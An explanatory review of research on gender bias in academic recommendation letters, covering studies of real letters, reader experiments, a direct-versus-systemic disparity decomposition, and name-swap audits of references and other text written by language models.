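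Kahn, Ceci and Williams (2023), in *Exploring gender bias in six key domains of academic science*, reviewed research published from 2000 to 2020. The review was an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree about a question examine the evidence together. They concluded that men and women on the tenure track fare about equally in recommendation letters. The review deserves weight because each side gave up some of its earlier positions. However, it is not fully independent of the physics study, because Ceci and Williams helped write both, and the period it covers ended before either of the large economics studies appeared.

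These results make a large bias against women across all of academia unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence against a small one. Hochleitner and colleagues found their gap of 3.5 points in 8,624 letters, about four times as many as the physics study had for its two fields combined. A study of a single field could easily miss a gap of that size, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different measures.

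Referees may also have become more careful in the three decades or so since the medical faculty letters were written, which could explain some of the disagreement. Residency applicants are also at an earlier career stage than faculty candidates, so their referees have less research to praise or doubt.

### Could the candidates explain the gaps?

Even a well-measured gap does not prove bias, because the men and women in these studies may have differed in other ways. If the men simply had better records, the gap should shrink when researchers control for those records. In the economics letters, controls that included publications, research field and university left the gap in ability letters almost unchanged, at 3.53 points instead of 3.55, and widened the gap in grindstone letters from 2.30 to 2.80. Any difference between the candidates that explains these gaps would have to be one that hardly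 shows up in a CV.

Employers ask for letters because an adviser knows things that a list of publications does not show, such as whether the best idea in a joint paper came from the student. Madera and colleagues doubt that major differences remain after their ten controls, but none of those controls measures originality or independence.

Hirtle and Kovner warn against treating later success as a measure of ability, which makes it a doubtful test of whether referees judged candidates accurately. They found that women published about a third fewer papers in leading journals than men in their first few years, even after accounting for their letters. But publication also depends on other people's judgement. Hirtle and Kovner cite research in which women's papers in top economics journals received about 25% more citations than similar papers by men, which suggests that editors held women to a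 higher standard. A weaker letter may also lead to a worse first job, with less time for research and fewer useful colleagues.

The same uncertainty affects the null results. If women who stay in particle physics have had to be better than the men around them, then equally warm letters understate their ability. Bernstein and colleagues considered this possibility and examined 234 candidates who had letters from both men and women other than their main adviser. The differences between male and female referees were no greater in this group than in the full collection, which counts against the idea that men in particular were underrating women. This comparison cannot show whether referees of both sexes did so, and Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that candidates' qualifications may have differed in ways they did not measure.

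There is fairly good evidence in economics, and more tentative evidence in psychology, of a small average gap in how referees describe men and women. The evidence that bias causes this gap is weaker in both fields. No archive of real letters describes the same person both as a man and as a woman, so Hochleitner and colleagues went on to run experiments with invented candidates.

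## Experiments on how readers react to wording in letters

Researchers can invent a candidate and change only the wording of the letter, so any difference in how readers respond must come from the words. Madera and colleagues cite an experiment by Applegate, Cable and Sitren in which professors were more likely to invite a hypothetical applicant to interview after reading a strong letter than after reading a weak one. Strong and weak letters differ in many ways at once, so Madera and colleagues changed one sentence to test whether a single doubt raiser matters.

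### One altered sentence

Researchers emailed a survey to professors across the United States, who could forward it to colleagues. Of the 305 who took part, about 43% were psychologists, and the rest worked in fields such as sociology, engineering and business. Each professor read a one-page letter recommending "AA" for a junior post at a leading research university. The letter mentioned two published papers, a third nearly ready to submit, and AA's willingness to teach others.

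A sentence about AA's future as a researcher immediately followed the introduction. It had five versions, all ending with the prospect of AA building an independent research programme. Each letter also used either "he" or "she" for AA, which made ten combinations. The professors then rated AA's competence in research and in teaching on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Version | Key words | Research | Teaching |
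|---|---|---|---|
| Control | "will be a solid independent researcher" | 3.78 | 5.10 |
| Negativity | "does not have the skills to be the best researcher" | 2.89 | 5.02 |
| Hedging | "uncertain that AA has the potential" | 3.43 | 4.87 |
| Faint praise | "will become better than average" | 3.52 | 4.66 |
| Irrelevant information | "is an avid skier and enjoys photography" | 3.96 | 4.86 |

The negative sentence lowered AA's research rating by 0.89 points, or about 0.7 of a standard deviation. Teaching ratings did not differ significantly between versions, so the professors seem to have let a doubt about research affect only their research ratings.

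The paper reports significant harm from only two types of doubt raiser, negativity and hedging. Press accounts of the experiment also list faint praise as harmful. The distinction between hedging and faint praise is doubtful, because their scores differed by only 0.09 points.

The evidence on hedging also looks weaker than the paper suggests. Based on the published averages, spreads and group sizes, the 0.35-point gap between hedging and the control has a standard error of about 0.24, so it could easily be due to chance. The group sizes add up to 281 rather than 305, but the gap would not be significant however the missing 24 professors were distributed. The effect of negativity is 0.89 points with a similar standard error, so it is much less likely to be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that one blunt criticism lowers ratings, but only weak evidence that subtler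 doubts do.

Madera and colleagues found no significant difference between the penalties for men and women. In the raw averages, negativity lowered a male AA's score by 1.25 points and a female AA's by 0.55. But only about 30 professors read each combination, so the experiment could have missed a real difference in either direction. Pronouns were the only clue to AA's gender, and 36 of the professors could not remember it afterwards.

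Even the control letter was lukewarm. It used the word "solid", which academics rarely mean as high praise, and its research rating fell below the midpoint of the scale. The same doubt raiser might stand out more, and do more harm, in a glowing letter.

### What the penalty costs women on average

In the real psychology letters, negativity was 4 percentage points more common in letters for women than in those for men, and hedging was 5 points more common. Multiplying these differences by the penalties from the experiment gives a rough estimate of what the extra doubt raisers cost women:

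- negativity: 0.04 × 0.89 = 0.036 points
- hedging: 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.018 points
- total: about 0.05 points

This is about 4% of a standard deviation. Adding faint praise (0.06 × 0.26 = 0.016) brings the total to 0.07 points. The estimate assumes that real doubt raisers do as much harm as the invented ones, that their penalties add up, and that readers penalise men and women equally.

An average loss this small can still decide a single case because the loss is spread unevenly. About four in every 100 letters for women contain a negative remark that would be absent if women received such remarks at the same rate as men. Each of those four letters loses 0.89 points, while most of the others lose nothing.

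Suppose two professors each rate one of two equally good candidates, and only one candidate's letter contains the negative sentence. If ratings follow a bell curve with the spread seen in the experiment, the candidate with the negative sentence will get the lower rating about 70% of the time, rather than the 50% expected without it. That difference may decide who gets a department's last interview place.

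A real committee would probably react less to one sentence because it would also have a CV and two or three other letters. But each additional letter could contain a doubt raiser too.

### Talent or effort

Hochleitner and colleagues tested the effect of praise instead of doubt. In July 2022 they invited 13,185 academic economists in 21 countries to take a survey, and 1,020 completed it. The researchers randomly assigned 514 to act as recruiters and 506 as referees. Everyone read about a PhD student, named either Julia Miller or Thomas Miller, who was at a top-20 university and had a promising paper on taxation.

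The recruiters saw three versions of the final paragraph of a reference. These described the candidate as an "extremely bright and creative deep thinker" (the ability version), an "extremely hardworking and dedicated researcher" (the grindstone version) or "a great candidate" (the neutral version). The recruiters then chose the version that would most persuade them to offer an interview.

No job depended on their answers, so the researchers also set up a small labour market on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. One hundred candidates took two quizzes on finance, mathematics and history. Another 959 people acted as recruiters and 959 as referees, all with at least an undergraduate degree. Each recruiter chose among three candidates of the same gender, one with each type of letter, and earned £0.10 for every question the chosen candidate answered correctly in the second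 quiz. The recruiters could not see the quiz results, so they had to rely on the letters.

| Recruiters and candidate | Chose ability | Chose grindstone | Chose neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, woman | 60.8% | 20.9% | 18.3% |
| Economists, man | 56.2% | 25.9% | 17.9% |
| Online, women | 60.7% | 28.0% | 11.3% |
| Online, men | 54.5% | 31.5% | 14.0% |

Recruiters clearly preferred the ability letter for both men and women. The gender differences were smaller and less certain. After controlling for the recruiters' characteristics and the order of the letters, economists were 9.1 percentage points less likely to choose the grindstone letter, which praises effort, for Julia than for Thomas, a statistically significant difference. This gives some support to Trix and Psenka's worry that such praise serves women badly. The equivalent gap online was 3.3 points and could be due to chance.

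These percentages show which letter recruiters preferred, but not how strongly. The economists also rated from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to interview the candidate with each letter, and the median was 9 for all three. An employer with plenty of interview places might therefore invite the candidate with any of the letters. Wording matters more when many excellent candidates compete for a few places, as they do for academic jobs in economics.

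### Why referees choose the weaker letter

The referees chose which of the three letters to send. Neither experiment found a significant overall difference between the letters they chose for men and for women. The economists were 2.8 percentage points less likely to choose the ability letter for Julia, which is close to the gap in real letters but far too small for a sample of about 500 to detect.

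Hochleitner and colleagues found larger differences when they divided the referees by their views on gender. They called economists "informed" if they knew recent research on gender bias in the profession, and "uninformed" otherwise. Uninformed economists were 14 points less likely to choose the ability letter for Julia than for Thomas, while informed ones were 13 points more likely. Online referees with "stereotyped" views, who associated men with ability or women with effort, were 15 points less likely to choose the ability letter for a woman than for a man. The other online referees were 8 points more likely.

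These differences need confirming in a new sample. Hochleitner and colleagues acknowledge in a later draft that they did not preregister the split by gender views. Informed economists may also have guessed what the survey was about. The researchers measured the economists' knowledge with a list of five papers, which included an earlier study by three of the team on gender differences in reference letters.

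The researchers asked online referees what they thought most recruiters believed, not what the referees themselves believed. A referee could therefore be labelled "stereotyped" for expecting recruiters to hold the stereotype, even without sharing it.

Referees' guesses about which letter would work best could explain which one they chose. The ability letter worked best for both men and women. Among online referees with stereotyped views, 64% guessed this correctly for a man but only 26% did for a woman. The gap was smaller among uninformed economists, at 69% and 59%. Online referees earned £0.50 if a recruiter hired their candidate, so they had good reason to send the letter they thought would succeed.

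When Hochleitner and colleagues controlled for these guesses, the gap in ability letters shrank from 15 points to 6 among stereotyped online referees and from 14 points to 3 among uninformed economists. Neither remaining gap was statistically significant. A referee can thus disadvantage a woman while trying to help her. But the referees made their guesses after choosing a letter, so some may have been justifying their choice.

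Online referees also knew the candidate's score on the first quiz, which was always 5, 6 or 7 correct answers. Among referees with stereotyped views, the share choosing an ability letter for a man rose with his score, from 30% to 50% to 69%. For a woman, the shares were 28%, 39% and 35%. Each figure comes from only about 50 referees, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a higher score seems to have earned women much less credit for talent than it earned men.

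The experiments may also explain why the gap is easier to see in real letters. Uninformed economists were more often male and senior, as are the people who write most real references. Hochleitner and colleagues found a stronger gender pattern among senior referees in the archive of real letters. When they reweighted the archive to match the survey's mix of gender, seniority and university ranking, the gap shrank and was no longer significant.

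### Separating direct and systemic disparity

Hochleitner and colleagues split the hiring gap into a direct and a systemic part to see how the choices of referees and recruiters combine. They used the approach of Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) in *Systemic Discrimination*. In an example from that paper, racial discrimination by the police can make hiring unequal even when an employer treats all criminal records alike.

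For letters, the split takes one step of algebra. For any type of letter, let w and m be the shares of women and men who receive it, and let W and M be the chances that a recruiter hires a woman or a man who has it. That letter's contribution to the hiring gap is w × W − m × M. Subtracting and adding w × M gives:

w × W − m × M = w × (W − M) + (w − m) × M

The direct disparity is the sum of w × (W − M) over all types of letter. It measures the difference in how recruiters treat women and men with the same letter. The systemic disparity, the sum of (w − m) × M, is the gap that would remain if recruiters treated women as they treat men but the letters still differed.

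Suppose referees write ability letters for 40% of women and 60% of equally good men, and neutral letters for the rest. Recruiters hire 54% of women and 50% of men with ability letters, and 24% of women and 20% of men with neutral ones. Then:

- women hired: 0.4 × 54% + 0.6 × 24% = 36%
- men hired: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%
- direct disparity: 4 points in women's favour with either letter
- systemic disparity: −0.2 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = −6 points

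The total is 4 − 6 = −2 points. An auditor who compared only candidates with identical letters would conclude that recruiters favoured women, even though women were less likely to get the job.

In the experiments, Hochleitner and colleagues paired each referee's letter with a randomly chosen recruiter and counted the candidate as hired if that recruiter had picked the same type of letter. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. Positive numbers in the table are percentage points in women's favour.

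| Referees | Direct | Systemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All economists | +3.1 | −2.0 | +1.1 |
| Informed economists | +3.4 | +4.2 | +7.6 |
| Uninformed economists | +2.8 | −7.4 | −4.7 |
| All online referees | +0.4 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Online, not stereotyped | +0.1 | +4.0 | +4.1 |
| Online, stereotyped | +1.0 | −6.2 | −5.2 |

Among all economists, the letters removed about two-thirds of women's direct advantage. When referees held uninformed or stereotyped views, women were about 5 points behind men. In the full online sample, the letters slightly helped women, so the experiments do not show that references disadvantage women in general.

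The figures are less precise than they look. Averaging over 1,000 pairings removes the effect of chance in who was paired with whom, but the uninformed and stereotyped groups each contain fewer than 300 referees. The letter gaps behind the two negative totals are also uncertain, and the one among economists is significant only at the 10% level.

The direct advantage of 3.1 points arises because women did relatively well with ability letters, which the economists sent more often than grindstone letters. Each recruiter had to pick exactly one of three letters, all for candidates of the same gender, so the percentages for each gender add up to 100% and cannot show a general preference for women.

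Questions about one candidate at a time give better evidence that recruiters favoured women. On the 10-point scale, economists rated themselves about half a point more likely to interview Julia than Thomas, whichever letter they saw. When online recruiters considered one candidate alone, they were about 8.6% more likely to hire a woman than a man. These answers support the finding that women had a direct advantage, but not the exact size of that advantage.

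In another experiment, Bohren and colleagues found that differences in the language of recommendation letters for men and women can lead to systemic discrimination in hiring for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. According to Hochleitner and colleagues, this part of the work relied on large language models.

### Does agentic wording always help?

The experiments on doubt raisers and on praise for talent did not test agentic or communal wording. The case for agentic wording rests partly on Madera, Hebl and Martin's analysis of the same psychology letters, which found that applicants described in more communal terms were rated less hireable. This is only a correlation. A letter full of praise for someone's kindness may also include less about their research, which could explain the lower ratings. Even if communal wording harms a candidate, agentic wording may not help, especially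 if the candidate is a woman.

The main reason to doubt that agentic wording helps women is backlash, the social penalty that Heilman and colleagues describe for women who go against stereotypes. A reader may accept that an assertive woman is capable but like her less, so the wording's effect depends on how much the reader cares about capability and likability.

Suppose an agentic letter raises anyone's competence rating by 0.5 points and lowers a woman's likeability rating by 0.4, while leaving a man's unchanged. If competence counts for 70% of the decision and likeability for 30%, a man gains 0.35 points and a woman gains 0.35 − 0.12 = 0.23. If competence counts for 40% and likeability for 60%, a man gains 0.20 but a woman loses 0.04. The same letter could therefore improve a woman's chances of getting one job and reduce her chances of getting another.

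Hochleitner and colleagues considered a related worry, that referees hold back praise for a woman's ability because it might make her seem unlikeable. The recruiters in their study showed no sign of disliking women who were praised for ability. If anything, their preference for the ability letter was stronger when the candidate was a woman.

This is encouraging, but it does not rule out backlash against agentic wording. Calling a woman "bright" credits her with talent but does not suggest that she takes charge. All three versions of the letter also described the candidate as "pleasant and collegial", which could have reassured readers who might otherwise have disliked her. The letter in the doubt raiser experiment likewise paired leadership in the laboratory with a willingness to help others.

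A direct test would use pairs of letters like the two about R. Half the readers would see a woman's name and half would see a man's, and all of them would rate competence and likeability separately before deciding whether to hire. Some letters would need to leave out any reassurance about the candidate's warmth.

How much better letters could help women depends on whether recruiters reward the same wording equally for men and women. Systemic disparity is the difference in the letters men and women receive, multiplied by the effect of those letters on men's chances of being hired. Suppose agentic letters raise a man's chance of being hired by 10 points but a woman's by only 2, and that 60% of men and 40% of women receive them. The systemic disparity is then 0.2 × 10 = 2 points against women, but giving women the same letters as men would raise their average chance of being hired by only 0.2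 × 2 = 0.4 points.

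## Audits of references and reviews written by language models

The experiments on readers used several differently worded letters about one candidate. In audits of language models, researchers instead give a model one set of facts under different names and check whether the letters it writes differ.

### How a name-swap audit works

The method comes from correspondence experiments, in which researchers send employers matching applications under different names. *Auditing the Use of Language Models* (2024) explains the assumption behind them: two otherwise identical people from different groups should receive similar decisions, so a difference is evidence of discrimination. For model-written references, the researchers:

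1. write a prompt that asks for a reference and gives the candidate's record, such as R.'s three years as a project engineer
2. copy the prompt and change only the name and pronouns, so that one version describes Hannah and the other Eric
3. generate a letter from each version in a fresh chat, and repeat this for many different records
4. score the wording of every letter in the same way
5. compare the two letters in each pair and average the differences.

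In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) applied this design to references for trainee surgeons. They switched off ChatGPT's memory and deleted each chat before starting the next, so that one letter could not affect the next.

Hannah's and Eric's letters will inevitably differ somewhat, because a model's wording varies at random. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025), a study of AI feedback on student essays, measured this variation by resubmitting 300 essays unchanged.

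Names that suggest a person's race also suggest social class and may be more or less familiar, and *AgentFairBench* (2026) concludes that no name-based audit can fully separate the three. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that both the size and the direction of a measured bias can depend on the cue used to signal a group. An audit's result therefore may not hold for names and prompts other than those it used.

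### ChatGPT and Alpaca in 2023

Wan and colleagues carried out the first audit of model-written reference letters. They began by asking ChatGPT for 120 letters from minimal prompts. The odds of agentic words appearing in men's letters were 1.18 times the odds for women's letters, while the ratio for communal words was 0.91. The ratios for ability, standout and leadership words were all between 1.06 and 1.08, and professional words showed no difference. With so few letters and no margins of error, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

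The researchers' main test used Wikipedia biographies. They swapped names and genders so that each career belonged to both a man and a woman, then collected 6,028 letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca. Given versions of the same biography, ChatGPT praised a woman as "great to work with" and a man as "a standout in the industry". The researchers picked such examples by hand, so the averages are better evidence.

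Wan and colleagues used classifiers to find the share of sentences in each letter that were agentic, positive or formal. They published the results as t-values, which grow with the number of letters and so say little about the size of a gap. If half the letters were for men, the t-values convert to these gaps in men's favour, in standard deviations:

| Share of sentences | ChatGPT | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
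| Agentic | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Positive | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Formal | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The two smallest gaps, in ChatGPT's formality and Alpaca's positivity, are significant only at the looser 10% level the researchers used. The agency gaps are far too consistent to be due to chance, but modest. With a gap of 0.27, a randomly chosen man's letter would be more agentic than a randomly chosen woman's about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

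The agency figures also depend on the early classifier that later labelled only two-thirds of Wan and Chang's test sentences correctly. Random errors would make a real gap look smaller. But if the classifier's labels depended on the word "she" itself, it could have created part of the gap.

### Invented details

A biography rarely says whether someone is pleasant to work with, so a model that praises a candidate's manner usually has to make this up. Wan and colleagues used another model to check whether the biography supported each sentence in a letter, and treated unsupported sentences as invented. In one pair of letters about a comedian, the invented part described the woman as having an "infectious personality" and the man as having "natural comedic talent".

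The researchers concluded that the models amplify gender bias when they invent content. They used one-sided tests to check whether invented sentences scored higher than the full letters for men and lower for women. ChatGPT's invented sentences were more formal and more positive than its full letters for men, and less agentic for women. Alpaca's were more positive for men, and less formal and less agentic for women.

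The tests that found no such effect all had p-values of 0.99 or 1.00. In a one-sided test, a value so close to 1 means that the difference runs clearly in the opposite direction. These results therefore suggest that the invented sentences were more positive and less agentic than the full letters for both men and women, in both models. Formality rose for both genders in ChatGPT's letters and fell for both in Alpaca's.

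The tests therefore show that invented sentences differ from the rest of a letter, but not that they widen the gap between men and women. To test that, the researchers would have had to compare the gender gap in invented sentences with the gap in supported ones. Invention remains a plausible source of bias, because the facts constrain the model least there.

### Gender and race in three kinds of text

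Wan and Chang extended the bare-prompt test to three models: GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, and two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each model wrote 2,400 biographies, 600 reviews of professors and 2,400 reference letters. The prompts included the person's name, race, gender, and occupation or department.

The table compares the gender difference in agentic-communal ratio gaps for existing texts and the three models. A positive figure means more agentic wording for men.

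| Type of text | Existing texts | GPT-3.5 | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 10.1 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| Professor reviews | 1.9 | 6.6 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Reference letters | 4.6 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 |

All three models favoured men in every type of text. A gap of 10 points means that about one sentence in 20 was communal for a woman and agentic for a man.

Reference letters also varied by race, and were most agentic for White candidates and least agentic for Black candidates. The four racial groups' scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points in letters by GPT-3.5 and Mistral, and about 5 points in letters by Llama 3. Llama 3's professor reviews had the largest racial differences, at about 9 points.

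Wan and Chang emphasise that bias was greatest at the intersection of race and gender, and that GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 gave Black women the least agentic professor reviews. Their evidence is that scores varied more across the eight combinations of race and gender than across the four racial groups or, usually, the two genders. But variation across the eight groups reflects both the racial gap and the gender gap, so it would often be larger even if Black women faced no penalty beyond the separate effects of race and gender.

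This can be checked with their figures. If the two gaps simply add up, the variance across the eight groups should be:

4/7 × gender variance + 6/7 × race variance

For GPT-3.5's reference letters, this gives 4/7 × 43.6 + 6/7 × 8.0 = 31.8, and the actual figure was 32.2. Across all nine combinations of model and text, simple addition accounts for 89% to 99% of the variance. Black women got less agentic descriptions almost entirely because two separate gaps, one by gender and one by race, added together.

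In *Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude write answers to job interview questions. They too found gender bias in line with stereotypes, across models, question types and jobs.

### Are models more biased than people?

Wan and Chang conclude that model-written text is more gender-biased than human writing, but their evidence is weak, and for reference letters they have none. They could not find a large public collection of human letters, so they used letters that models had written from biographies in the 2023 audit. The 4.6-point gap in those letters and the 9 to 11 points in the newer ones were therefore both measured in model-written text. The difference may mean that supplying a biography roughly halves the gap, although the models and occupations also differed.

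Mistral's gap was only 0.8 points larger than the gap in the human-written biographies, and the other two models had smaller gaps. The occupations also differed. The human-written biographies covered 28 professions, including surgeons, pastors and accountants, while the models wrote about 12 groups, such as students, dancers and podcasters.

The professor reviews give the best support for the claim. For the same departments, all three models had a much larger gap than the students who wrote the real reviews. (The students' gap is 1.9 points in one of the paper's tables and 1.5 in another.) But the students were describing professors who had taught them, while the models were given only a name, race, gender and department, which may have made them more likely to rely on stereotypes.

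None of these audits had referees and models write letters of the same length from the same file, as a fair comparison would require. There is also no single human standard to compare with, because letters vary so much between fields. *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation* describes one study of 735 applicants in radiology in which women's letters were more agentic than men's, and another of 332 applicants in surgery that found the reverse.

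Audits could measure gendered wording by testing how well a classifier predicts a candidate's gender from the text alone. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) trained classifiers on real academic letters after removing explicit references to gender, and they predicted gender correctly up to 68% of the time. Running the same test on model-written letters from the same files would show whether they contain more or fewer gender clues than letters written by people.

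### When the prompt reverses the gap

In the spring of 2023, before the audit with Wikipedia biographies appeared, Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024) tested how much the purpose of a letter matters. For *What's in a Name?*, they registered their predictions in advance and collected 1,400 letters from ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. Research assistants typed each prompt by hand, as an ordinary user would. Each prompt gave only the letter's purpose and a name from a list of 200 that have been popular in the United States.

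In letters for an early career award, ChatGPT praised Abigail's "willingness to help others" and credited Nicholas with "groundbreaking discoveries", though it had no information about either. For five of the six prompts, letters for women referred to other people more often than letters for men did. For four, they contained more communal words or "words to avoid", such as "hardworking".

The gender difference in agentic wording, by contrast, was inconsistent across prompts. Women's letters contained less agentic wording than men's when the prompt mentioned an "early career award" or a "kind colleague award", but more when it used the longer versions, an "outstanding biological scientist" award or a "hardworking and compassionate colleague" award. The two prompts about a research position showed no difference.

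These reversals are hard to reconcile with a fixed tendency to describe men as leaders. They also make it risky to draw conclusions from a single prompt, however many letters it produces. A model's developer could pass an audit with one prompt and fail it with another that a user would consider almost the same.

Kaplan and colleagues also generated 100 letters each for James and Mary with a single prompt. Mary's letters contained more communal words and more agentic words than James's. A ratio of agentic to communal sentences could hide this, because it shows only the balance between the two.

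### Newer models

Mao and colleagues audited ChatGPT with GPT-5 in October 2025, using 30 pairs of prompts about different relationships between a surgeon and an applicant. The table shows the average percentage of words in each category.

| Type of word | Letters for Eric | Letters for Hannah |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 2.15% | 2.11% |
| Communal | 0.88% | 0.86% |
| Tentative | 0.93% | 0.87% |
| Negations | 0.41% | 0.50% |

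None of these differences was significant, and the letters were about equally long. But the researchers found that Hannah's letters contained more auxiliary verbs, personal pronouns and words about communication, and concluded that ChatGPT's letters differ systematically by gender.

Their data do not support this. They tested 30 measures, not counting two that simply checked for gendered words, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. None of the three differences remains significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. All three also disappeared when the researchers repeated the study with the name Alex and changed only the pronouns. A new difference appeared in words such as "loyal" and "dependable", but it was not significant after correction either.

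The result is encouraging, but the study was too small to rule out bias. It could reliably detect only gaps of about half a standard deviation or more, which is roughly twice the agency gap in ChatGPT's letters from 2023.

A much larger study found clear stereotypes in recent models, though in persuasive messages rather than references. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, for short messages to a man or a woman. When asked to persuade a brother to learn a language, Llama 3.3 called it a "game-changer" for careers, while its message to a sister promised "quality time together".

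Another model, GPT-4o, compared the messages in each pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever came first. In all 13 models, messages to women tended to be warmer and more communal, and messages to men more direct and agentic. Human readers noticed the same pattern in Llama 3.3's messages, and it also appeared in GPT-5 mini's messages in 15 other languages. GPT-5 showed a larger overall gender difference than the older GPT-4.1, so newer models are not necessarily less stereotyped.

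GPT-5 therefore showed a clear gender pattern in one study and almost none in the other. The tasks may explain the difference. A persuasive message addresses the man or woman directly, so a model might adapt its tone to what it expects that person to like, whereas a reference describes the person to somebody else. Pauli and colleagues also had a judge compare 150 pairs of messages directly, which can pick up differences that word counts miss.

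Researchers have studied schools and workplaces less. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* tested models including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that gender affected feedback on essays more when it was implied than when the prompt stated it. Audits that state the candidate's gender in the prompt may therefore understate the bias in ordinary use.

For performance reviews, the main evidence is a test by Textio, a company that sells writing software to employers. Textio reports that ChatGPT was more likely to include negative comments about personality in feedback for people with female-sounding names. This would be a more serious problem than a few missing agentic words, but researchers without a commercial interest need to confirm it.

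### Doubt raisers in model-written letters

Almost nobody has looked for doubt raisers in model-written references. Kaplan and colleagues come closest, reporting in their summary that women received more "communal or doubt-raising language" on four of six prompts. But that phrase refers partly to their list of words to avoid, which includes praise such as "helpful" and "hardworking". Such words may undersell a candidate, but they do not express doubt the way "might not be the best" does.

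Their counts of tentative words and negations come closer to measuring hedging and negativity. Letters for women had fewer negations on at least three prompts and fewer tentative words on at least two, the opposite of what they had predicted. GPT-5's letters showed no significant gender difference in either.

Even these counts are a poor substitute for trained coders. "I cannot recommend her highly enough" contains a negation but expresses no doubt about the candidate, and word counts miss most faint praise and irrelevant information.

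Open doubts are probably rare in model-written letters, because the models praise almost everyone. Kaplan and colleagues had to drop their measure of positive tone because nearly every letter had the top score. The letters that Mao and colleagues collected averaged 97 out of 99 on a similar scale and had about one negative word in every three or four letters. By contrast, human coders found at least one doubt raiser in more than half of the real psychology letters.

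A doubt raiser could tell the reader more about a candidate when few letters contain one. Suppose human referees include a doubt raiser in 60% of letters for weak candidates and 40% of letters for strong ones. Finding one then multiplies the odds that the candidate is weak by 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. If letters drafted by a model contain one for 10% of weak candidates and 2% of strong ones, finding one multiplies those odds by 10 ÷ 2 = 5.

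This holds only if the doubts come from the facts or from the referee's own notes. If the model adds "may" or "potentially" at random, the word gives no information about the candidate, but it could still alarm a reader who is used to unbroken praise. Even a small gender difference in the use of such words could then do harm.

When every letter calls its subject exceptional, readers may also look for concrete achievements instead and may distrust letters without them. Trix and Psenka called such letters "letters of minimal assurance" and found them more often for women. An audit that counts only what a letter contains would miss these omissions.

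Most prompts in the audits so far contained nothing unfavourable, so the models had little reason to express doubt about the candidate. A better test would include a weakness, such as a missed deadline, and check whether the model states, softens or omits it equally often for men and women.

### Where in training the pattern arises

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Stereotypes could come from the pretraining text, the later training, or both.

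Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, examined this in OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data and a copy from each stage. They used the 7B version, which is small by current standards. They compared the pretrained model with copies saved after three further stages:

- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers
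- direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers
- reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a computer can check.

Each copy wrote stories about people in 15 occupations, covering their skills, background, ambitions and daily life. The prompt stated the person's gender for half of the 19,200 stories.

The pretrained model presented women slightly more favourably than men, by 0.20 standard deviations. Later training made the stories less favourable for both, but the drop was smaller for women, so their advantage grew. Occupation mattered far more than gender, with a gap of 2.15 standard deviations between teachers and mechanics.

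The stories' variety changed in the opposite direction. The pretrained model wrote more varied stories about women than about men, but later training reversed this. Variety in stories about men rose by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations over the pretrained model in each of the later copies. In stories about women, it rose by 0.27 after the first stage, and the increase was no longer significant after the other two. If references follow the same pattern, women's letters could be just as warm as men's but more alike, which would make it harder for any one woman to stand out.

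When the prompt left gender out, later training made the model more likely to write about a woman. After the final stage, the odds were about three times the pretrained model's. But the carpenters and mechanics it wrote about were still overwhelmingly male, so later training had not removed the stereotypes about particular jobs.

Gadhia and colleagues could not trace this shift to the fine-tuning examples, which contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones and mostly associated the 15 occupations with men. They also cite Thaler and colleagues, who found that pretraining an earlier OLMo model amplified the links between gender and occupation in the original text, and that instruction training only partly reduced them.

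This evidence suggests that job stereotypes come mainly from pretraining and that later training stages change how they appear. The OLMo 3 study did not measure agentic and communal wording, so it does not settle where that wording comes from. The prompts also asked the model for stories rather than evaluations of anyone's work.

### The wording of the request

A name-swap audit keeps the request the same, but real referees word their requests differently. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, tested whether these differences affect the result. They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One style was more direct, and the other used features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as "maybe", "we" and "lovely".

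GPT-4, Llama, Gemma and Mistral tended to answer the requests in the woman-associated style with simpler text. GPT-4's replies to these requests were also less formal, but no less polite or confident. Adding a man's or woman's name as the sender had almost no effect. Simpler writing is not always worse, but Van Koevering told Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, that an AI judge usually rated the replies to the direct requests as more authoritative and competent.

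The models may simply have copied the style of the request. Van Koevering and Field argue against this because the complexity of the requests explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the replies. But that figure describes the variation among all the replies, so copying could still account for much of the gap between the two styles.

None of the documents was a reference. If the same pattern holds for references, a referee who hedges when asking for a draft could get a plainer letter for every candidate, male or female. This could still disadvantage women, because they more often have female referees.

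The resulting gap would probably be small. Suppose that every female referee and no male referee used the woman-associated style, and that the style lowered a reader's rating of a letter by half a point on a 7-point scale. In Hirtle and Kovner's economics letters, the share written by women was 7 percentage points higher for female candidates than for male ones. Female candidates would therefore lose an average of 0.07 × 0.5 = 0.035 points relative to male candidates.

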